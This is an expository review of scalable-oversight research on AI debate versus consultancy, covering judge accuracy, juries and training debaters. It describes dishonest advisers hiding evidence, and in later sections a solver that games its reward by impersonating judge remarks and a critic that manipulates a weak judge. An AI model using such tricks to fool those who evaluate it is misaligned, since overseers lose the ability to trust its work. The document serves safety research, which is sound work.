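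In one consultancy, a careful judge used such quotations to catch the consultant leaving out evidence. The question asked for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Asked to fill a gap in a passage, the consultant quoted the words on either side of one sentence and left that sentence out. The word positions revealed the omission, and the judge demanded the missing sentence, which read "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge then settled on the right answer. Michael and colleagues note that this kind of success was unusual.

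| Condition | Number | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human debaters, the true answer usually won. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the story would have answered only about 92.5% correctly. Judges scored better on average in human debates (−0.89) than in human consultancies (−1.24). A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

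The ten-point difference between human debate and consultancy is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and remains so after allowing for differences between judges. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the participants had more practice at judging debates than consultancies. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers cautioned that the experiment covered only one kind of task.

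### How the wrong answer won

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong. There were only about 25 of each, and several causes could apply to one case. The main ones were:

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
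| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Honest side said something false and was caught | 8% | 4% |

In consultancy, the dishonest side won mainly by hiding evidence. The researchers published one question about a spy story that one judge got right after a debate and another got wrong after a consultancy. The question was why a Russian agent, Pashkov, sold small arms to some Cubans. The true answer was that he wanted scapegoats, and the false answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In both the debate and the consultancy, the dishonest side relied on Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the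 United States".

In the debate, the honest side quoted a later scene in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. The consultant never quoted that scene. When the judge asked for the best evidence for the other side, the consultant mentioned that the police had caught the Cubans with weapons, but not that Pashkov had framed them. The judge asked for the beginning and the end of the story, but the scene was in neither. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the false answer with 60% confidence, but suspected that the consultant was hiding something.

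A dishonest debater usually won only when someone else made a mistake, because an opponent could supply what the liar left out. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present useful evidence from the story. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. One such debate was about whether a narrator who had killed someone was at odds with himself or ruled entirely by logic. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear on his cheek, and the dishonest one quoted his claim to be "a being of logic". The judge stopped there, expecting nothing useful to follow, and gave the false answer a 70% probability.

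In another debate, the person defending the true answer deliberately lied about the plot. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the false answer. Irving and colleagues recommend telling judges to vote against anyone caught in a falsehood. Michael and colleagues did not do this, because even an honest person can misread a story, but judges usually voted that way anyway. An honest debater's mistake can therefore lead the judge to choose the false answer.

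Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled debaters and more patient judges would remove many of these errors, whereas more skilled consultants would only hide things better. That is plausible, but more skill would also help the dishonest debater. The researchers also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked.

They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. (They also say that consultants "obfuscate" evidence, but mean only that the consultants hide passages from the judge.) This finding is only weak evidence that such arguments are rare, because the debaters could settle most of these questions with a few passages, revealing 3.5% of the story on average. An honest debater who knows the story can look up the scene that contradicts a false claim. The physics debaters had no text to consult, and their arguments depended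 on long chains of judgements.

### GPT-4 as a debater

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges also rated it much worse than people at answering its opponent.

GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the false answer, and 74% when it defended the true one. Human consultants who defended a false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Participants found that they could sometimes expose GPT-4's false answers by asking it to summarise the whole story or make the case for the other answer.

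Michael and colleagues interpret the four accuracy figures as evidence that more skilled arguers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from either human figure, so this trend is suggestive at best. Khan and colleagues later found that debate was more accurate than consultancy when AI debaters were given stronger prompts, again using stories the judge could not see.

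### Finding evidence or exposing bad reasoning

The main objection to these results is that the judges may have gained from seeing the right passages, not from hearing one debater expose the other's reasoning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on questions about hidden articles. The judges did better after a debate than with the question alone, but no better than when they were given the article to read. Elasky and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier studies that some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence, because the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text.

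The amount of evidence quoted can't explain the human results. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters and revealed more of the story overall (5.8%), yet their judges did worse. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to quote the passage that the other side would rather leave out. This favours the truth, as Milgrom and Roberts predicted for parties with opposed interests. But this setup tests whether a liar can hide a fact, not whether a judge can follow an explanation of why an argument fails.

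An experimenter could separate the two by showing some judges the quotations from a debate without the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not do this, but the first study by Parrish and colleagues did, and there the arguments added nothing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a related comparison: judges were right on 65.7% of hard questions after a debate, 62.0% after hearing a separate adviser for each answer, and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. Most of the gain over a single adviser therefore came from hearing a case for both answers, even without replies between the advisers.

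### Advisers made to defend a wrong answer

The even split between honest and dishonest consultants also makes consultancy easier to beat, and the human results show by how much. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest consultants. If there were equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones to reach 74% overall. For a consultant who defends the true answer in a share *r* of cases, the judge's accuracy would be

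0.88*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*).

This reaches debate's 84% when *r* is about 0.86. A judge could do as well with a consultant who is right six times out of seven as with a debate, and slightly better by always believing that consultant.

Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a deceptive consultant will learn to defend it. Roger gave a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat debate on QuALITY.

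A commenter replied that this assumes what is in doubt. A consultant could give a layperson equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. The layperson might accept either one alone, but in a debate would have to choose between them. Another commenter defended the even split, saying that a consultant who chooses its answer can only be fairly compared with a debate in which one side also chooses.

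The even split matters less when asking whether lying works. Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time, and dishonest human debaters only 16%. Honest advisers' success rate went from about 88% without an opponent to 84% with one. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI models chose their own answers. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, a model that had chosen correctly did slightly worse, while one that had chosen wrongly did much worse. They did not train the models to persuade the judge, though, so this was not a test of Roger's prediction.

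## Experiments where the judge sees the evidence but is less able

If the judge can read everything the debaters can, a liar gains nothing by leaving out a passage, and the honest side can't win just by quoting it. The judge needs help only because the debaters know more or reason better. This is closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind, and debate has worked less well in these experiments.

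### Weaker judges with the whole problem in view

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2024. They used nine sets of questions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, formal logic and very difficult science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a small model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

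When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But on the six sets where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The small advantage appeared only when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Extra turns, worked examples and asking the judge to reason step by step all made little difference.

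The researchers suspect that the judges' training was partly to blame, because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. Later experiments have tried to find out why debate helps some judges and not others.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues asked a weaker model to judge a stronger model's solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one grid into another. In consultancy, the judge decided after the stronger model had defended its solution. In debate, a critic, which was a second copy of the stronger model, also argued for or against the solution before the judge decided.

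The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, so a judge could do fairly well by approving everything. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "wrong", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and then averaged the two results. For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejected solutions that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 60.8% of the time. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

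The table shows the five pairings of debater and judge. Qwen and gpt-oss are openly available models, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1, points) | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
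|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because consultancy worked better with them. In the three pairings that gained, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about the same share of correct ones. The drop in wrong acceptances matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

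Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

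The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The figures for checking cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how carefully judges checked when a critic misled them.

#### When the critic is wrong

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics and reported gains in five of eight cases. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This gap doesn't prove that the critic misled the judge, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. But the researchers concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping"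 a critic that was usually right, despite instructions to check.

Merely following the critic works only as long as the critic is sincere. The critic in this experiment could agree with a correct solution and gained nothing by attacking it. A commenter objected that the format was a "scaffolded grader", meaning a more elaborate way of marking answers, rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial, and said they wanted to test both kinds in training. Their results therefore show that a second opinion can expose a sincere mistake, but not what happens when a critic has to attack a solution it knows is correct.

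The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it rewards judges who give both verdicts about equally often. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate beat consultancy by about 11 points on both logic pairings and by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen pair, and these gains were statistically significant.

In the mathematics results, whether debate helped depends on the comparison. With gpt-oss, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, which the researchers count as a gain for debate. But it was 0.750 when the judge saw the solution without any arguments. In that case, debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

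#### Rebuttals that change nothing

In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the judges did just as well after reading only the solution and the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the honest side wins by narrowing in on a false claim over several rounds. These debates had no rule that narrowed the dispute, so rebuttals may have added little to a sound first objection. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

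### Arguing for what the debater does not believe

If models argue badly for claims they don't believe, experiments that assign a false answer will make honesty look stronger than it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

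All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it preferred those that went against the model's beliefs. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, but they acknowledge that this may not be true of AI. They interpret the persuasiveness result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

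The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time on average. The researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs, but if it shared the debaters' views, arguments for those views would win more often even if they were worse. The result would then reflect the advantage of agreeing with the judge rather than of sincerity. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment also can't show whether true claims beat false ones.

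Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as a person likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose its side. The models often abandoned their own view for the one they expected the judge to prefer, but they rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. This is a problem for formats that let debaters choose their answers, because a debater who knows the judge's prejudices may defend those instead of the truth.

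### People who start with a mistaken belief

Two experiments measured what human judges believed before a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The debaters had reference sources to cite, so any improvement in the judges' assessments may come partly from seeing new evidence.

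| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy came mainly from judges with mainstream views. For these judges, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

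Rahman and colleagues' figures also show how often lying worked. A consultant who defended the truth convinced the judge about 84% of the time, and one who defended a falsehood about 63%. With an opponent present, the honest side's rate fell 14 points to 70%, and the dishonest side's fell 33 points to 30%. Human consultants and debaters in the hidden-story experiment showed the same pattern, although the honest side's rate fell much less there.

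Carro and colleagues (2026) drew their questions from ten technical subjects that few people know well. For each subject, about half of the participants began with a true general belief and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true and the false claim, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

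The 507 participants were divided among five experiments. In three of these, they judged the same claim before and after reading a debate:

| Group | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges working alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judges about to discuss it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Judges about to discuss it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the first improvement is statistically significant, and that group's accuracy had started unusually low. The honest side won between 54% and 63% of these debates, a modest advantage. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although judges became more confident.

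In another experiment, participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the claim they had judged beforehand. The debate may have corrected the underlying belief, but the result is not clearly better than chance.

The judges' confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust. Judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of verdicts met that threshold.

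### AI judges with the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The stronger judges could already answer most of the questions, so the researchers had no reason to expect them to improve much.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
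| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, started with the right answer almost three-quarters of the time. After reading both sides, it chose the dishonest debater slightly more often than the honest one, so training a model on its verdicts would not reward arguing for the truth.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Carro and colleagues think this may explain why both Claude Sonnet 4, which is fairly close to the debaters, and the small open models did worse. But the human judges improved, even though their gap was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when judges learn something new from it, which fits the human results better. Most of the human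 judges knew little about these technologies, whereas the AI judges had probably seen the facts in training.

To see whether debate could correct a mistaken AI judge, the researchers instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers further toward whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. A single consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Hearing both sides seems to have given this judge arguments for what it already believed.

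Other models were easier to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But telling a judge to hold a belief is a poor substitute for the judge actually holding it. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, but a judge that refused may have been following the instruction to hold the belief without weighing the arguments.

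### Errors that every judge makes

A judge who sometimes makes random mistakes can still be useful, because asking again or asking someone else will usually correct them. Systematic errors, which the judge makes every time, are more dangerous. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate.

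Recursion can make the problem worse, because the outcome then depends on the judge getting one small claim right. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of such claims but always wrong about the other 5%. A liar who can influence where the debate ends will try to end it on a claim the judge gets wrong. Training would reward a debater for finding these claims, even if nobody had told it that they existed.

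A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, who has won and judged major debating tournaments, credited Voudouris with a similar point. The commenter compared it to trends in competitive debating, where speakers pick up buzzwords.

#### How much a jury could help

Suppose that three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them is right with probability

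3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 0.6, the majority of three judges is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, so voting is less accurate than a single judge. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one judge, however many there are.

A diverse jury helps because different judges are less likely to be wrong about the same claim. If three judges each have a blind spot covering 5% of claims, and the blind spots are unrelated, at least two judges will be wrong about only 0.7% of claims. That is a great improvement for claims chosen at random, but less reassuring against a debater who searches for claims that mislead most of the jury, since some still exist.

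#### What the panels did

When Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts by voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant, but most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only one to four points, and discussing the debate with other people added nothing.

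To test what happens when judges share an error, the researchers built panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed a narrow majority to hold either the true or the false belief. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, voting brought no significant gain, and seven judges were no better than three. Forcing the judges to agree was worse than letting them vote. In panels where the majority held the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during a discussion that had to end in agreement.

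When a panel consisted of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than those with the wrong answer. In mixed panels, they gave in less often:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
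| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-judge panels of copies, the judges who were right had also been more confident than those who were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference between right and wrong minorities in these panels was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for confidence. The judges were also not lying, since their instructions told them what to believe, and models may hold on to an instructed falsehood more firmly than to an instructed truth.

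The results for mixed panels are more encouraging for juries. Discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The contrast in how minorities behaved was also clear with seven judges, but not with three.

However, the mixed panels combined different models with different personal backgrounds, such as age and education, which the researchers had written into the instructions, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in mixed panels, which would have been the most direct test of a diverse jury. Their debaters defended claims fixed in advance, so no debater could search for a claim that most of the jury would get wrong.

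## Whether training to win favours the honest debater

Training a model to win debates makes it better at defending false answers as well as true ones. This favours the honest debater only if training helps the honest side more than the dishonest side.

Researchers often measure this with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

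1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A model can have one rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones. Let *A* be how much higher its rating is for true answers. When two copies of the model debate each other, the honest win rate is

*h* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)).

If training adds 300 points to both ratings, *h* stays the same, even if the debates become more skilful. If *A* starts at zero and training adds 300 points for true answers but only 200 for false ones, *h* rises from 50% to 64%. If the gains are reversed, *h* falls from 50% to 36%.

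### Early results with hidden stories

The first evidence that skill favours the truth comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now several generations old. The debaters argued about stories that the judge could not see, and software verified their quotations. The researchers did not train the debaters. Instead, a model wrote several versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism, which helped less.

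The researchers made 20 debaters from four models in this way and ran a tournament. Models had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. The table shows how often judges were right with some of the most persuasive debaters and consultants.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
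| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula above, 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the true answer, and 88% to about 350.

Skill had the opposite effect with consultants. Selecting the most persuasive arguments helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. But the same models served as debaters, so the presence of an opponent probably explains why skill favoured the right answer in debate.

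Recent evidence from human listeners also suggests that truth has less of an advantage when a single persuader is skilled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were more persuasive than people overall, but gained less from arguing for the truth. Unsure listeners found true and false claims equally persuasive, and falsehoods did worse only with listeners already confident of the truth. The researchers suggest that truth's advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive, but they also consider a simpler explanation, that models argue best for positions they are biased towards.

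The debate results of Khan and colleagues depended heavily on quotations. Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because a liar could invent a different story. Judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they also read arguments. Better debaters used more verified quotations, so part of the skill that favoured the truth was finding evidence. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers adjusted the instructions to make this rarer. A model that didn't concede might have reduced the honest debater's advantage.

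*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first experiment in which training debaters to win made judges more accurate. The debater was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge again could not see the story. The model wrote two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and received a score based on how confident the judge became in its answer. Training pushed it towards the more convincing version, whichever answer it was defending, and never used the answer key. By the end, the model's rating implied that it would win 67% of its debates against an average version of itself, up from 31% before this training, and judges were right four percentage points more often.

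Consultants that trained in the same way also became more convincing, but judges became no more accurate with them. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge they had not trained with, while the consultants' skills carried over much less well. Competition therefore seems to have encouraged debaters to give better evidence, but there was little sign that it worked by exposing errors. Judges did just as well after one speech from each side, when nobody could reply, as after two.

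### Training a solver against a critic

In both of these experiments, the researchers assigned the answers and hid the evidence from the judge. Kenton and colleagues did neither in their 2026 training experiment. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right and did not change during training.

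The solver chose its own answer, and the critic gained whenever the judge rejected that answer. This put the critic on the side of the truth only when the answer was wrong.

For comparison, the researchers trained the solver with the same judge but no critic, and also trained it directly on the answer key.

| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
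| Judge alone | 72.6% | falls |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key, but this amounts to only two percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that debate avoided the later fall in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and when to stop training.

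#### How accuracy collapsed without a critic

The fall is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. The solver that faced no critic began adding comments to its solutions that were made to look like remarks from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. It also declared some problems flawed and presented shortcuts in an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

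Suppose the judge reads 100 solutions, of which 75 are right:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Quality of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| After hacking | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.94 | 0.34 |

The solver's reward has gone up, although its solutions are no better. The last column uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure Kenton and colleagues chose. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts that are uncorrelated with whether a solution is right. Before hacking, the judge is 73 percentage points more likely to approve a right solution than a wrong one. Afterwards the difference is only 19 points, so the solver gains much less from getting the answer right.

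In the actual experiment, this measure fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Training therefore seems to have preserved truth's advantage without increasing it, unlike in the tournament with hidden stories.

The researchers also found that models learned to fool the judge faster when they trained on fewer problems. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, models may generally learn to persuade more easily than they learn to find correct answers.

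Slower training may explain some of the stability. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much each update changes the model) to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A solver that changes more slowly takes longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. However, accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, and the solver never started impersonating the judge. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help show how much of the stability comes from the critic and how much from slower training. The comparison of peaks also uses only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty.

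#### Why debate stopped short of the answer key

Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different points in training to find out whether the debaters were still improving. After about 40% of training, later versions no longer did consistently better against the same opponents, and there was no clear sign that the two sides were cycling through the same strategies. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with the answer key.

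One possible reason is that the judge was hard to convince of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic and left the solver unchanged. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The judging rule may also have weakened the honest side. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to lose when the opponent exposed a false statement, but here the judge ruled only on the final answer. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so when the critic points out a mistake, the judge may still have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than checking one step.

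### Critics that fool the judge

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In an accompanying post, Kenton and colleagues write that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think debaters trained without such restrictions would probably learn to manipulate the judge by default.

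Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the solution. Its instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them.

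The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic has an advantage because it speaks after reading the solution, while the solver must prepare for every objection. This makes the test stricter, but a word limit that stops the critic from bluffing may also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

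#### An experiment where the critic took over

Another team trained debaters on mathematics problems in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. Its solver became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver that faced no critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

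It may seem strange that the solver improved while the judge got worse. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a right solution and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The side defending the truth wins *a* of the debates about right solutions and 1 − *b* of those about wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the honest win rate is

(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2,

which is above one half whenever *a* is greater than *b*. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a solver with the right answer usually loses, but it still does better than a solver with the wrong one. The honest win rate is 57.5%. Training compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem, so it still favours the right answer. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, *a* and *b* are both zero, and the solver has nothing to learn from. This could be what happened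 in the early runs at Google DeepMind, when the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the tasks and models. The other team's model could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well, which Kenton and colleagues think is why that team restricted the model's private reasoning. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the model's parameters.

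These differences may explain why debate had more room to help in one experiment than in the other, but not why only one team ended up with a critic that dominated the judge. The word limit is a more likely explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the judge until they limited its length. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since in both, a critic with few restrictions learned to exploit the judge. It is less clear why the other team's solver kept improving while the solver in Kenton and colleagues' early runs collapsed. The other team trained for only about 100 steps, so its solver might have collapsed with more training.

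It is also uncertain how much the critic's training contributes. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. But they also mention a small test in which other researchers approximated training by generating many arguments and choosing the best. There, adding a critic made solutions to programming problems more accurate, but optimising the critic added little.

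### Debaters told to mislead

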